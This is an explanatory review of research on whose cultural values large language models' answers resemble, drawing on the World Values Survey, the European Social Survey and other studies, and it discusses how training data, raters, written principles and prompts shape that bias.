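The best-known test of which people a model's answers most resemble dates from 2023, and OpenAI has since replaced the model it tested several times. Researchers have repeated the test with newer models, other surveys and individual respondents. Most find that models' answers are closest to those of people in rich Western countries, although the closest country is often not the United States. They disagree about whether the models' answers resemble those people's answers or are only slightly closer to them than to everyone else's.

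### "Which Humans?"

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues treated OpenAI's GPT as one more country in the World Values Survey. The human data came from 94,278 people in 65 nations who took part in the survey's seventh wave. The researchers asked the model the same questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each, to match the number of people the survey interviews in a typical country. Cleaning the data left 262 variables. The results don't give a version number for GPT.

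The researchers first built a similarity tree by joining the two most similar populations, then the next most similar, and so on. GPT ended up beside the United States and Uruguay. The next closest group was Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest from GPT.

In a principal component analysis, GPT was close to much the same populations as before on the first two components, which captured 34.3% of the variation, but it was an outlier on the third and fourth. The paper therefore found both that GPT is unlike any human population and that the populations nearest to it are mostly WEIRD. These findings are compatible because even the nearest populations can be far from GPT.

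In the main analysis, the researchers correlated each country's average answers with GPT's across all the variables to get a similarity score for each country. They then correlated those scores with the countries' cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 of them. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues had developed this distance measure in earlier work by adapting an index from population genetics that compares the variation between two populations with the variation within them. The correlation was strongly negative (r = −.70), so GPT's answers tended to be less similar to those of populations that were culturally further from Americans. The correlation remained strong when the researchers used ranks and when they accounted for similarities between neighbouring countries.

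That figure is not fully independent evidence, because Muthukrishna's index is also calculated from World Values Survey answers. A model that copied the average American would produce a strong negative correlation almost automatically. The correlations with measures from outside the survey are more informative. GPT's similarity to a country correlated at .85 with both the country's score on the United Nations' Human Development Index and the logarithm of its income per person, and at .69 with the share of its people who use the internet. A country's wealth may therefore predict GPT's resemblance to its people better than their similarity to Americans does.

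Atari and colleagues also used the triad task, which does not ask about attitudes. A participant sees three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and picks the two that are most closely related. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo is used on hair. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair by category, which psychologists call analytic thinking, while people elsewhere more often pair by relationship, which is called holistic thinking. The researchers queried GPT 1,100 times with 20 triads and compared its answers with those of 31 human populations. Its answers were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. All but one of the human groups had taken the test on a psychology website, whose visitors are probably more educated than their compatriots, so this is a weaker benchmark than a national survey.

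The last task tested how people describe themselves. When psychologists ask people to complete sentences that begin "I am", WEIRD participants mostly mention personal traits, while others mention more family ties and social roles. The researchers told GPT to list ten ways in which "an average person" might identify themselves, again 1,100 times, and its lists favoured personal characteristics. The answers are not strictly comparable, because the human participants were describing themselves and GPT was describing somebody else. Still, the task shows that GPT described people in general in rather Western terms, which matters to anyone who asks a model what "people" want.

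Atari told IT Brief Australia in March 2026 that the team had repeated the analysis with newer models and with questions in Spanish, and that the results were largely unchanged (*AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*).

### Five versions of GPT on the cultural map

Tao and colleagues asked five OpenAI models, released between May 2020 and May 2024, the ten questions of the cultural map. To get default answers, they used a prompt that named no country. They worded this prompt ten ways, but GPT-3 answered only one version because OpenAI withdrew the model before they began varying the wording. They then measured each model's distance from 107 countries and territories.

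| Model | Nearest | Farthest | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden 0.24, Norway 0.58, Denmark 0.74 | Jordan 5.14, Libya 5.04, Ghana 4.99 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4 | Australia 0.86, Iceland 0.97, New Zealand 0.98 | Jordan 4.19, Moldova 4.17, Tunisia 4.11 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands 0.21, Switzerland 0.28, Iceland 0.31 | Jordan 4.34, Libya 4.22, Tunisia 4.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o | Finland 0.20, Andorra 0.21, Netherlands 0.45 | Jordan 4.10, Libya 4.00, Ghana 3.95 | 2.42 |

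GPT-3's average distance was 2.39, almost the same as GPT-4o's four years later, so successive versions did not move steadily closer to the rest of the world.

All five models leaned towards self-expression. They varied more between traditional and secular values, and Tao and colleagues describe GPT-4o as more secular and GPT-4-turbo as more traditional. But the distances they report suggest that this difference is small. GPT-4-turbo was 0.21 from the Netherlands and GPT-4o was 0.45, so the two models were at most 0.66 apart on the map. Both were more than 4 from Jordan.

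The United States is not among the nearest countries in the table. *Measuring the Machine* notes that the United States is closer to the survival end of the map than Australia and the Nordic countries. A model that leans strongly towards self-expression will therefore tend to land past the United States, near Scandinavia. Atari's team found the United States among GPT's closest neighbours partly because they used 262 variables, many of which have little to do with the map's two axes.

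### Newer models and other questionnaires

The models in both studies are now obsolete, but the lean towards self-expression has lasted. In June 2026 *The Economist* placed 25 frontier models on the same map. According to long extracts in the Why Evolution Is True blog post *More biases of AI models* (2026), most of the models fell in the secular and self-expressive quarter, along with most Western democracies. They were generally more secular and more self-expressive than the countries in that quarter.

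The exception was Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. It was high on self-expression but more traditional than nearly all countries. In *AI Worldviews* (Tunguz, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash, from China's Alibaba, were close together at the far end of self-expression. GPT-4o was in almost the same place as DeepSeek R1. Yet DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the traditional–secular axis.

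Single positions on this map are noisy, so chance could explain some of the distance between the two DeepSeek models. It is much less likely to explain the lean towards self-expression that most of the models share. The lean is not confined to models from American companies. *The Economist*'s test included Chinese models, and *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which compared ten Chinese models with ten American ones, concluded that the Chinese models also reflect American values.

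Researchers agree less about which country a model most resembles. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) instructed GPT-5 to answer as an average person, without naming a country. GPT-5's distance from the United States was 87 on the study's own scale, compared with 187 from India, 202 from Iran, 205 from France, 237 from China and 255 from Japan. By this measure GPT-5 leaned specifically towards the United States. A general lean towards rich Western countries is hard to reconcile with France being slightly farther away than Iran.

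Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different result in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026), which tested it on 55 World Values Survey questions, chosen mainly because countries disagree strongly about them. Its answers correlated best with the averages of Germany (r = .86), the Netherlands (.85) and New Zealand (.84), and worst with those of Libya (.28), Pakistan (.29) and Myanmar (.34). The United States came 14th, at .77. Each correlation rests on 52 usable questions, so the margins of error are wide (.77 to .92 for Germany and .63 to .86 for the United States). The ranking near the top is therefore uncertain, but Claude's answers clearly correlated better with Germany's averages than with Libya's. Another study, by the Toronto company Transformer Lab, found leading models closer to Canadian than to American opinion on a range of social and political questions, as reported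 in *The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American* (McIntyre, 2026).

These results are a reason to avoid "American" as a general description of the bias. The United States is more religious than most other WEIRD countries, so questions about religion and sexual morality will place a model that gives permissive answers closer to northern Europe. A questionnaire with fewer such questions can produce a different result.

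### Europeans compared one by one

National averages also don't show which people within a country a model agrees with. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), from Ghent University, compared ten models with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey, which interviewed people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 and several from the French company Mistral. Each model answered 47 questions about values and opinions 20 times, in English, without being told whose view to take. The researchers kept each model's most frequent answer to each question and dropped eight questions that at least one model would not answer.

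They then scored the agreement between a person p and a model m on each question:

A = 1 − |a_p − a_m| / R

Here a_p is the person's answer, a_m is the model's answer, and R is the number of options. If a person answers 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the model answers 5, the score is 1 − 3/11, or 0.73. A person's overall score is the average across questions.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, but these averages do not reliably show which model represents Europeans best, because the scoring favors answers near the middle of the 0 to 10 scale. A model that always answers 5 can never score below 0.55, while one that answers 10 can score as low as 0.09. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral's large model, which had the two highest averages, both tended to choose middle answers. Comparing one model's scores for different groups of people avoids most of this problem, and the researchers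 found that differences in how extreme people's answers were did not explain their main results.

Swedes had the highest scores relative to the average and Bulgarians the lowest. The gap between them was 0.09, or about one step per question on an 11-point scale. Scandinavian and central European countries generally had high scores, while some Balkan and Baltic countries had low ones. Overall, scores rose with education and income. People who were most comfortable on their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who found it hardest to manage. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslim and Eastern Orthodox respondents, the lowest-scoring religious groups. Muslims had the lowest scores of any social group, 0.035 below average. Wightman and colleagues suspect that the questions on gender equality and same-sex couples account for some of the gap between religious groups.

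The pattern that earlier studies found between continents also appears within Europe, among countries that most psychologists would class as WEIRD. Some results do not fit the idea that models simply echo whoever writes most online. People who spent the most time online each day had high scores, but so did those who spent the least. People in the countryside or on farms scored higher than those in big cities.

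Bulgaria is also poorer than Sweden, but social differences like this explain little of the variation between countries. When the researchers reweighted each national sample to match the whole survey on education, income, religion and the other social variables, the standard deviation between countries fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.0249 to 0.0241 for GPT-5.5. Bulgarians with the same measured background as Swedes would still, on average, agree less with the models.

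Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in people's scores, depending on the model. Adding 15 social variables raised this to between 28% and 43%, so over half of the variation was between people from the same country with the same social characteristics.

The results again depended on the choice of questions. The survey includes 21 short descriptions of people, based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, and respondents say how much each person is like them. On these more abstract questions, nationality explained much less for the GPT and DeepSeek models and for Mistral's medium-sized model. A test that covers only abstract values can miss disagreements between countries, because people in two countries may care equally about fairness or tradition and still disagree about immigration or same-sex couples.

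### A Western pattern or a pattern of its own

Atari's team had already called GPT an outlier. In 2024 Julien Boelaert and colleagues argued that models have idiosyncratic response patterns that match no human group. If that were the whole explanation, how closely a model's answers match those of people in a country should have little to do with what the country is like.

In *Whose Values Prevail?*, a paper for the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Instruct. It was already an old model, but they chose it because GPT-4 tended to put nearly all its probability on one option and refused more often. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer to 47 World Values Survey questions, then calculated the normalised Wasserstein distance between those probabilities and the answers from 64 countries and territories. One version of the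 prompt described an average person in an unnamed country, and the other named the country.

Qi and colleagues measured the five WEIRD traits separately: a Western or non-Western classification, years of schooling, industrial performance, income per person and political rights. When the prompt didn't name the country, each trait was associated with a smaller distance from the model. Because rich countries tend to have more schooling and more political rights, the researchers also entered all five traits in one regression covering both kinds of prompt. Only income and being Western still had a clear effect, and the effect of income was larger (standardised coefficients of −0.47 and −0.32). Even when the prompt named the country, the model matched East Asian societies and Russia about as well as Western ones, but matched poorer countries less well. "Which Humans?" similarly found a high correlation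 between national income and GPT's resemblance to a country. These results suggest that a country's wealth deserves more attention than whether it is Western.

A wholly idiosyncratic pattern would not produce such a gradient or explain why Libya, Jordan and Pakistan keep appearing among the most distant countries in studies of different models. But a gradient does not prove that a model resembles people in rich countries. Suppose that national averages on some question rise steadily with wealth, from 2 in the poorest country to 8 in the richest, and a model answers 10. Its distance falls from 8 points for the poorest country to 2 for the richest, yet its answer lies outside the range of national averages.

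Pourdavood put each question to Claude Sonnet 4 five times and got at least two usable answers on 47 of the questions. On 31 of these 47 (66%), Claude's answers fell outside the range of the averages of all 90 countries. For example, it rated homosexuality as justifiable at 10 out of 10, while the most accepting country averaged 9.02. He concludes that Claude holds positions "that no human population holds".

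This overstates the case, because he compares single answers with averages. A country can average 10 out of 10 only if every respondent chooses 10. Many individual Danes or Swedes would also fall outside the range of national averages, and on some questions everybody would. The last column below gives the number of possible answers outside that range.

| Question (scale) | Range of national averages | Claude's answer | Possible answers outside the range |
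|---|---|---|---|
| Drug addicts as neighbours (1–2) | 1.01–1.64 | 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Men make better leaders (1–4) | 1.73–3.69 | 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Homosexuality justifiable (1–10) | 1.12–9.02 | 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Death penalty justifiable (1–10) | 1.67–7.18 | 1 | 4 of 10 |
| Income equality (1–10) | 4.37–9.37 | 2 | 5 of 10 |
| Army takeover (1–11) | 2.87–8.58 | 1 | 5 of 11 |

On the question about drug addicts, any answer at all is "beyond" every country's average. A fairer test would apply the same calculation to individual respondents. Claude's 31 such answers out of 47 would be remarkable if a typical Dane gave 15, but would mean very little if a typical Dane gave 28. The same objection applies to *The Economist*'s map, where each country's point is an average over its people and each model's point is not.

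Comparing answers on fewer dimensions also makes a model look more human. When Pourdavood reduced the answers to the two axes of the cultural map, Claude scored 1.88 for self-expression and Denmark scored 1.87, and the overall distance between them was 0.35. By the same figures, Denmark and Germany are 0.65 apart, so Claude's position on this map could be that of a northern European country. GPT-4o was similarly close to Finland in Tao's study. The same set of answers can resemble Finland's on two summary scores but nobody's when a researcher looks at each question.

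How much a model's answers vary and how they combine are better evidence than averages that it has a pattern of its own. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answer every time on 40 of the 47 questions, even though Pourdavood used its most random setting. No country is unanimous on that many. Variation differs a lot between models. In the Ghent study, Claude Opus 4.6 never varied on 77% of the questions it answered, compared with only 15% for DeepSeek V4. Models can also combine values in ways that are rare among countries. Grok, for example, combines strong self-expression with very traditional values.

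A model could also resemble part of a country more than the whole. *The Economist* also asked the models questions from a regular poll of American voters. Most models leaned left, at least in English, and according to Why Evolution Is True, all of them were far closer to people who voted for Joe Biden in 2020 than to those who voted for Donald Trump. This result and the effects of education and income in the Ghent study make it plausible that the average answers of many models resemble those of educated, secular, liberal people in rich countries. There are many such people, but they are not a majority in any country that the World Values Survey covers, so a model that agrees with them will always look extreme when compared with national averages.

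The correction needed depends on which of these descriptions is right. A model that answers like the average Swede needs no correction for use in Sweden, but one that answers like liberal Swedish graduates, or like them but with less variation, misrepresents Swedes as well as Jordanians.

If a model's answers are more permissive than those of every group that wrote its training text, the mix of groups cannot be the only reason, because reweighting a sample can only give a result between the groups' averages. Pourdavood suspects Claude's constitution, the written principles that Anthropic uses in post-training. Consistently applying a rule to prefer the least discriminatory response moves answers to the end of the scale. But he tested only finished models, and separating the effect of such rules from that of the training text requires comparing models at different stages of training.

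## Where in training the bias enters, and what different training data changes

A company could find where the bias enters by training one model several times, each time changing only the training text, the people who judge its answers, or the principles that guide its post-training. That would be extremely expensive, and the leading developers reveal little about their data, so outside researchers rely on less direct evidence. They have questioned a model that had only learned to predict text, trained small models further on selected documents, and compared models from different companies and countries.

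The source of the bias affects the choice of remedy. A prompt or a little fine-tuning may be enough if post-training keeps a model from using what it knows about Kenyan opinion, but not if the training text never contained that information.

### A base model's summaries

*The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai et al., 2022) tested the original GPT-3. This base model had no post-training, so raters' preferences cannot explain the results. Over 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English, followed by French at 1.8%. English makes up about 45% of the web and is the first language of about 5% of people.

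The researchers, who had ties to more than ten countries, chose texts with a clear moral or political message, many of which conflicted with majority opinion in the United States. They told GPT-3 to summarise each text briefly or explain it to a second grader, and ran each test three to five times. When given part of Australia's firearms law, which treats gun ownership as a privilege that depends on public safety, GPT-3 responded with warnings about lost freedom. Its summary of Angela Merkel's 2015 remarks in favour of admitting refugees called for limits on immigration. In almost every set of runs, at least one output changed the central value of the original text, and the change was often smaller when the text's author was American.

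The study gives no overall count of such changes, and the same people chose the texts and judged the summaries. Some of the failures look more like poor summarising than American bias. One French summary described a passage from Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* as a call to rape, and GPT-3 got basic history wrong when it summarised a Lithuanian president's speech. It also failed completely on a speech by Malcolm X, who was American. The experiment still suggests that bias can appear before post-training, but it didn't compare GPT-3 with a model trained on a different mix of languages, so it could not measure how much the English text contributed.

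### Arabic names and the amount of text

More text in a language might seem the natural cure for a shortage of it, but Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found cases where frequent exposure did not help. They collected 58,086 names of people, places, dishes and other things associated with Arab or Western culture, along with 367 passages in which such names could appear, and prepared everything in both Arabic and English. In one test, a model had to pick out the name from a passage. These are the percentages that Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, got right:

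| Type of name | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Food | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |

The model recognised Arab names least well in Arabic, the language in which people write about them most. In another test, models judged which name best filled a gap in a sentence where only an Arab name made sense. They preferred Western names more often in Arabic than in English for nearly every type of name.

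Naous and Xu used a large public collection of web text to estimate how often models had seen each name. Models did best on names that appeared between about a thousand and 100,000 times. They did worse on rare names, but also on names that appeared more than a million times. Many of the most frequent Arab names are also ordinary words. The Arabic name of the dish makloube, for example, also means "flipped". The largest models barely reached 70% accuracy on common Arab place names with a second meaning, compared with nearly 90% on those without one. Western names written in Arabic letters seldom have a second meaning.

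Other languages that use the Arabic script add to the confusion. For instance, the name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane is also the Farsi word for "weight". Tokenization, the way software divides text into units called tokens, also affects performance. A very frequent word usually gets its own token, and models had the most trouble with single-token names. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which contain more of these tokens, did worse than models with medium-sized ones.

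These are correlations, and recognising a place name is very different from reporting what Egyptians think about divorce. But they show that a model can favour Western names partly because of how a language is written and divided into tokens. Adding more Arabic text alone would not fix that part of the problem.

### What extra text does to a model's opinions

The best experimental evidence that text changes the positions a model takes comes from research on government propaganda. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, started with Llama 2, a model with 13 billion parameters that had seen relatively little Chinese. They continued its text-prediction training on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

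- news articles scripted by the government
- other state-controlled news, matched to the first set by topic and date
- a random sample of Chinese web pages

They then gave each version standard post-training in English and asked it 144 questions about China.

After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other documents also made its answers more favourable, but less so. When the researchers asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and a version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages answered that it was, but a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

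Since the versions differed only in the added documents, those documents must have caused the difference, and post-training in English did not remove it. The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over most to languages with similar characters, such as Japanese. Anyone trying to correct WEIRD bias this way can shift a small model's answers with a few thousand documents, but mostly in the language of those documents, and a model already trained on a lot of text in that language may be harder to shift.

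The study also shows that text from a country does not necessarily represent its people. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages that matched government-scripted articles or items from an official news app. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not remove most of them.

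Commercial models show the pattern one would expect from such data. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, without knowing which language each answer came from. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions not about China. A further test covered 37 countries whose languages are spoken mainly within their borders. The less free a country's press was, the more favourable models tended to be to its government in that country's language.

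The problem may be worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Adding all the available Uyghur text would make the training data less Western, but much of that text would be official writing, and the views in it could be quite different from Uyghurs' own answers to a survey.

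### Ten Chinese models and ten American ones

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* tested whether language models take on the values of the country where their developer is based. If they do, Chinese models should answer more like Chinese people and American models more like Americans. The study covered ten models from each country, including several versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT and Claude.

The researchers gave the models two questionnaires, 20 times each. One was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2, which has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (whether people get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, and the researchers compared the models' ratings with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American participants. The other was a set of 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia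 and casual sex are justifiable, which 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents had answered. In the main comparison, the prompts did not give the models a nationality, and the models answered in Chinese when compared with Chinese people and in English when compared with Americans.

The researchers standardised the ratings so that each person and each model had an average of zero, then calculated the cosine similarity between them. For such ratings, this is the same as the Pearson correlation across questions, so it does not detect whether one respondent is more permissive than another about everything.

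American and Chinese models both answered more like Americans than like Chinese people on both questionnaires. On the values survey, their similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese people by an average of 0.30. The developer's country changed that gap by only 0.03 (roughly 0.32 for American models and 0.29 for Chinese ones). If the developer's country determined a model's values, the Chinese models would have answered more like Chinese people. On the moral questionnaire, the developer's country made no detectable difference.

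A few questions accounted for much of the gap on the values survey. The models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming government benefits without being entitled to them. Models from both countries and the American participants also rated statements about care much higher than the Chinese participants did.

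The values survey is better evidence than the moral questionnaire, although five models refused some of the survey's questions every time and were left out of the main comparison. On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. Something about the measure therefore favours Americans, although every model leaned considerably further towards them than the Chinese average did. The study also covered only two countries, so a model that answers like a German could look American.

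*Made-in China, Thinking in America* offers three speculative explanations for the result, all based on what the Chinese and American models have in common. The first is that about half of all web text is in English. The second is that developers everywhere use similar post-training methods, which often aim to make models "harmless". The third is that some models may have learned from other models' answers. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on the output of GPT models, and a model trained that way could pick up GPT's values along with its skills.

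The Chinese government's requirement that models embody socialist values did not bring their answers on sexual morality or corporal punishment close to those of the Chinese public. This is evidence against the idea that a model's values follow from where its developer is based, though a developer might still bring a model's answers close to the public's by deliberately changing the training data. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tries this by fine-tuning models of different origins, including Polish and Chinese ones, on survey answers.

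### The people who judge a model's answers

Available information suggests that the people who judge answers during post-training are also a narrow sample. In 2021 OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on a small set of texts written to express chosen values and had evaluators rate the results. Johnson and colleagues note that 74% of the evaluators were white and 77% were aged 25 to 44. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), such feedback usually comes from online gig workers, technology workers and university students, many of them from WEIRD populations.

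It is much less clear how far these people's own values pass into the model. An American can recognise good advice for a family in Jakarta, and a company's instructions may tell raters to set their own opinions aside. To find out, researchers could train copies of the same model on judgements from different populations. They can also put the same questions to a base model and the assistant made from it, but that comparison shows the effect of all of post-training, including the example answers and the written guidelines.

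Post-training could also create a Western default even if raters have no Western preference. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) tagged the cultural content of datasets from successive stages of training. Explicit references to culture were much rarer in post-training data, which contained more specialised tasks from fewer places. If few post-training examples involve a Kenyan family or an Indonesian funeral, a model gets little practice in using whatever it learned about them earlier. However, the study describes only datasets, so it does not show how much the drop in cultural references changes a model's answers.

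### Written principles

Anthropic applies Claude's constitution through a method called Constitutional AI. The model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and a model's judgements of which answers best fit the principles replace some human ratings. The principles are public, so anyone can check them for cultural assumptions.

Pourdavood, whose survey results placed Claude Sonnet 4 closest to Germany and the Netherlands, also tested how stable Claude's positions are. He turned each of his 55 survey questions into a request for advice. The question about homosexuality, for example, became a message from a father whose 19-year-old son had come out as gay and whose own parents wanted him to condemn it. Claude answered each request once with no location and once for each of 12 countries, with an added sentence saying that the user was writing from that country. Claude then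 rated its own advice on the original survey scale. A human coder who checked 40 of the answers gave nearly the same ratings.

The user's country made very little difference to Claude's advice, which shifted by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. In three quarters of the 545 comparisons with available survey data, Claude's position did not change. When it did, it moved towards the average opinion in the user's country 60% of the time. Claude left the matter to the user's own values or culture in only 3.5% of its replies. An Egyptian and a Swede who ask the same question are therefore likely to get much the same advice. The experiment provides little evidence about country prompts, because telling Claude where a user lives is different from telling it to answer as a local person.

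Pourdavood also repeated the original survey without the instruction to choose the option that best represented Claude's view. Refusals rose from 15% to 44%, but on the 33 questions that Claude answered both times, its answers were nearly identical (r = .98). A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had almost the same profile as Sonnet 4 (r = .96), so the values must come mainly from training. Pourdavood suspects that the constitution is the source, but these tests cannot separate its effect from that of the training text or the raters.

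A comparison with other companies' models makes the constitution less likely to be the main cause of Claude's individualism. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) measured how far models' advice on personal dilemmas favoured individual autonomy over family and community. Claude's and GPT-5.4's average scores differed by only 0.017 standard deviations, while Gemini was about 0.32 less individualist. If the constitution were the main cause, GPT-5.4 should have been noticeably less individualist than Claude. However, OpenAI also has written rules for its models, which could have a similar effect.

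Anthropic has also rewritten the constitution more than once. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the original list from 2022 had fewer than 350 words, a fuller version guided the first public Claude in 2023, and the current models follow a document from 2026. Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, so Pourdavood's results may not apply to Claude models trained on the current version. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* also points out that no such document can anticipate every value that might come up in millions of conversations.

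One of the early principles, meant to help with this problem, told the model to prefer the answer least likely to seem harmful or offensive to a non-Western audience. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* criticises this principle as a shortcut that reduces many perspectives to a single prompt. If the principle was still in use for Sonnet 4, it did not make the model's advice vary much between countries.

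The most useful experiment would change the principles and keep the rest of the training the same. Saffron Huang and colleagues describe a similar experiment in a 2024 conference paper. They collected principles from about 1,000 Americans through an online platform for public deliberation and trained a model on those principles. Pourdavood reports that this model showed less bias on several measures than one trained on the researchers' own principles. This suggests the choice of principles matters. But all the participants were American, so the test did not establish whether principles written by Kenyans would bring a model closer to Kenyan opinion.

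### Feedback from more countries

Researchers have also tried to get a wider range of people to judge models' answers. In 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants first described in their own words what they wanted an AI to do and rated how important various qualities were to them. Each then had up to seven conversations, some about their values or a controversial topic, and rated the models' replies. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reanalysed the ratings of 1,396 participants, who were born in 75 countries and lived in 35.

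PRISM's participants come from many countries, but they do not resemble the world's population. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with 530 of the same people, reports that 65% of the original participants described themselves as White and 6% as Asian, and that most had a university degree. PRISM therefore has much the same weakness as the psychology samples that covered many countries but a narrow range of education levels.

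*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* examines the participants' descriptions of what they wanted. It argues that people disagree fundamentally about AI, and that a model trained on only some people's preferences will distribute its benefits unfairly. The descriptions could help a company write better principles, but they cannot show whether a model trained on such feedback would be less biased.

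In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found a problem that recruiting more people cannot solve. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose the best of four answers to each. On most requests, two of the answers expressed contrasting values, either traditional and secular or survival and self-expression. A third answer was balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's default reply.

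People's preferences varied widely in all five countries, with an average near the balanced answer. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 models in English. The models' answers fell almost entirely in the secular and self-expressive quarter of the cultural map, which covered only 41% of people's preferences. A representative sample of Americans did not share the models' lean, so learning the average American's preferences cannot explain it.

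The answers that raters can choose from may be part of the explanation. In most preference datasets, models write all of them. Suppose that a person's score for an answer x is r(x) = w·t(x) + u(x), where t(x) is how traditional the answer is, w is how much the person values tradition, and u(x) covers everything else they like about it. In the standard model of such choices, the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is:

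P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

r(A) − r(B) = w·[t(A) − t(B)] + u(A) − u(B)

If both answers are equally secular, t(A) − t(B) is zero and w disappears from the formula. The choice then contains no information about how much the person values tradition, so a company could not learn this about people in Pakistan even from a million such choices.

When the researchers sampled four answers to the same request from a model, the set included an answer expressing traditional values only 15% of the time and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. When they instead told the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single reply, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. The models could evidently write such answers but seldom did so by default.

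Zhang and colleagues conclude that models do not lack knowledge of different values, but Sahu and colleagues criticise attempts to correct bias that assume the model already has enough cultural knowledge. Both could be right, since a model may be able to write a general religious message of condolence but have little knowledge of what people say at a funeral in Sulawesi.

The researchers then tested whether models could learn traditional, secular, survival and self-expression values from preference data. They tried one prompting method and three methods that train the model further. All four worked poorly with PRISM's original answers, even though these came from 21 models, but much better when the answers came from a single model told to make them diverse. Training on suitable feedback can therefore change which values a model expresses. But the researchers measured how often the adjusted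 model expressed a chosen value better than the original model did, and a model can improve on that measure without matching what people in any particular country think.

They used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries. It is more representative than PRISM and gives raters a more useful choice. But it includes no one from Africa or the Arab world, or from any of the countries that studies repeatedly find farthest from the models, such as Libya, Jordan and Pakistan. For those countries, wider feedback is promising but untested. To test it, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on conventional feedback and another on feedback from Jordanians, then compare both with Jordanians' survey answers.

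## Asking the model to answer as a person from a named country

Telling a model to answer as a Jordanian requires only one sentence and avoids the months it would take to collect feedback from Jordanians. *The American Ghost in the Machine*, for example, uses the instruction "You are an average person from France answering a survey question." Such an instruction can work only if the model learned something about French opinion in training that its default answers leave out.

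### Knowledge that default answers leave out

Models have knowledge about countries that they may not use unless the prompt names the country, at least when it comes to simple facts. Most pumpkins in Japan are green, and GPT-4o answers green when a question mentions Japan. When someone asks in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, without mentioning the country, it answers orange.

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) reported this example in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* and measured the same gap in seven models. They used multiple-choice questions, such as which of two names or cities was more likely in a given country. Models usually did better on an English question that began with "I live in" and the country's name than on the same question in the local language with no country named. The difference was usually above ten percentage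 points and reached 68 for one small model in Bengali. Starting the prompt with a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, removed much of the gap.

Opinions are harder for a model to get right than names, because text about Turkey is full of Turkish names but little of it indicates how many Turks think divorce is justifiable. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested everyday norms, which fall somewhere between names and opinions. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, would be in ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then estimated each society's average ratings.

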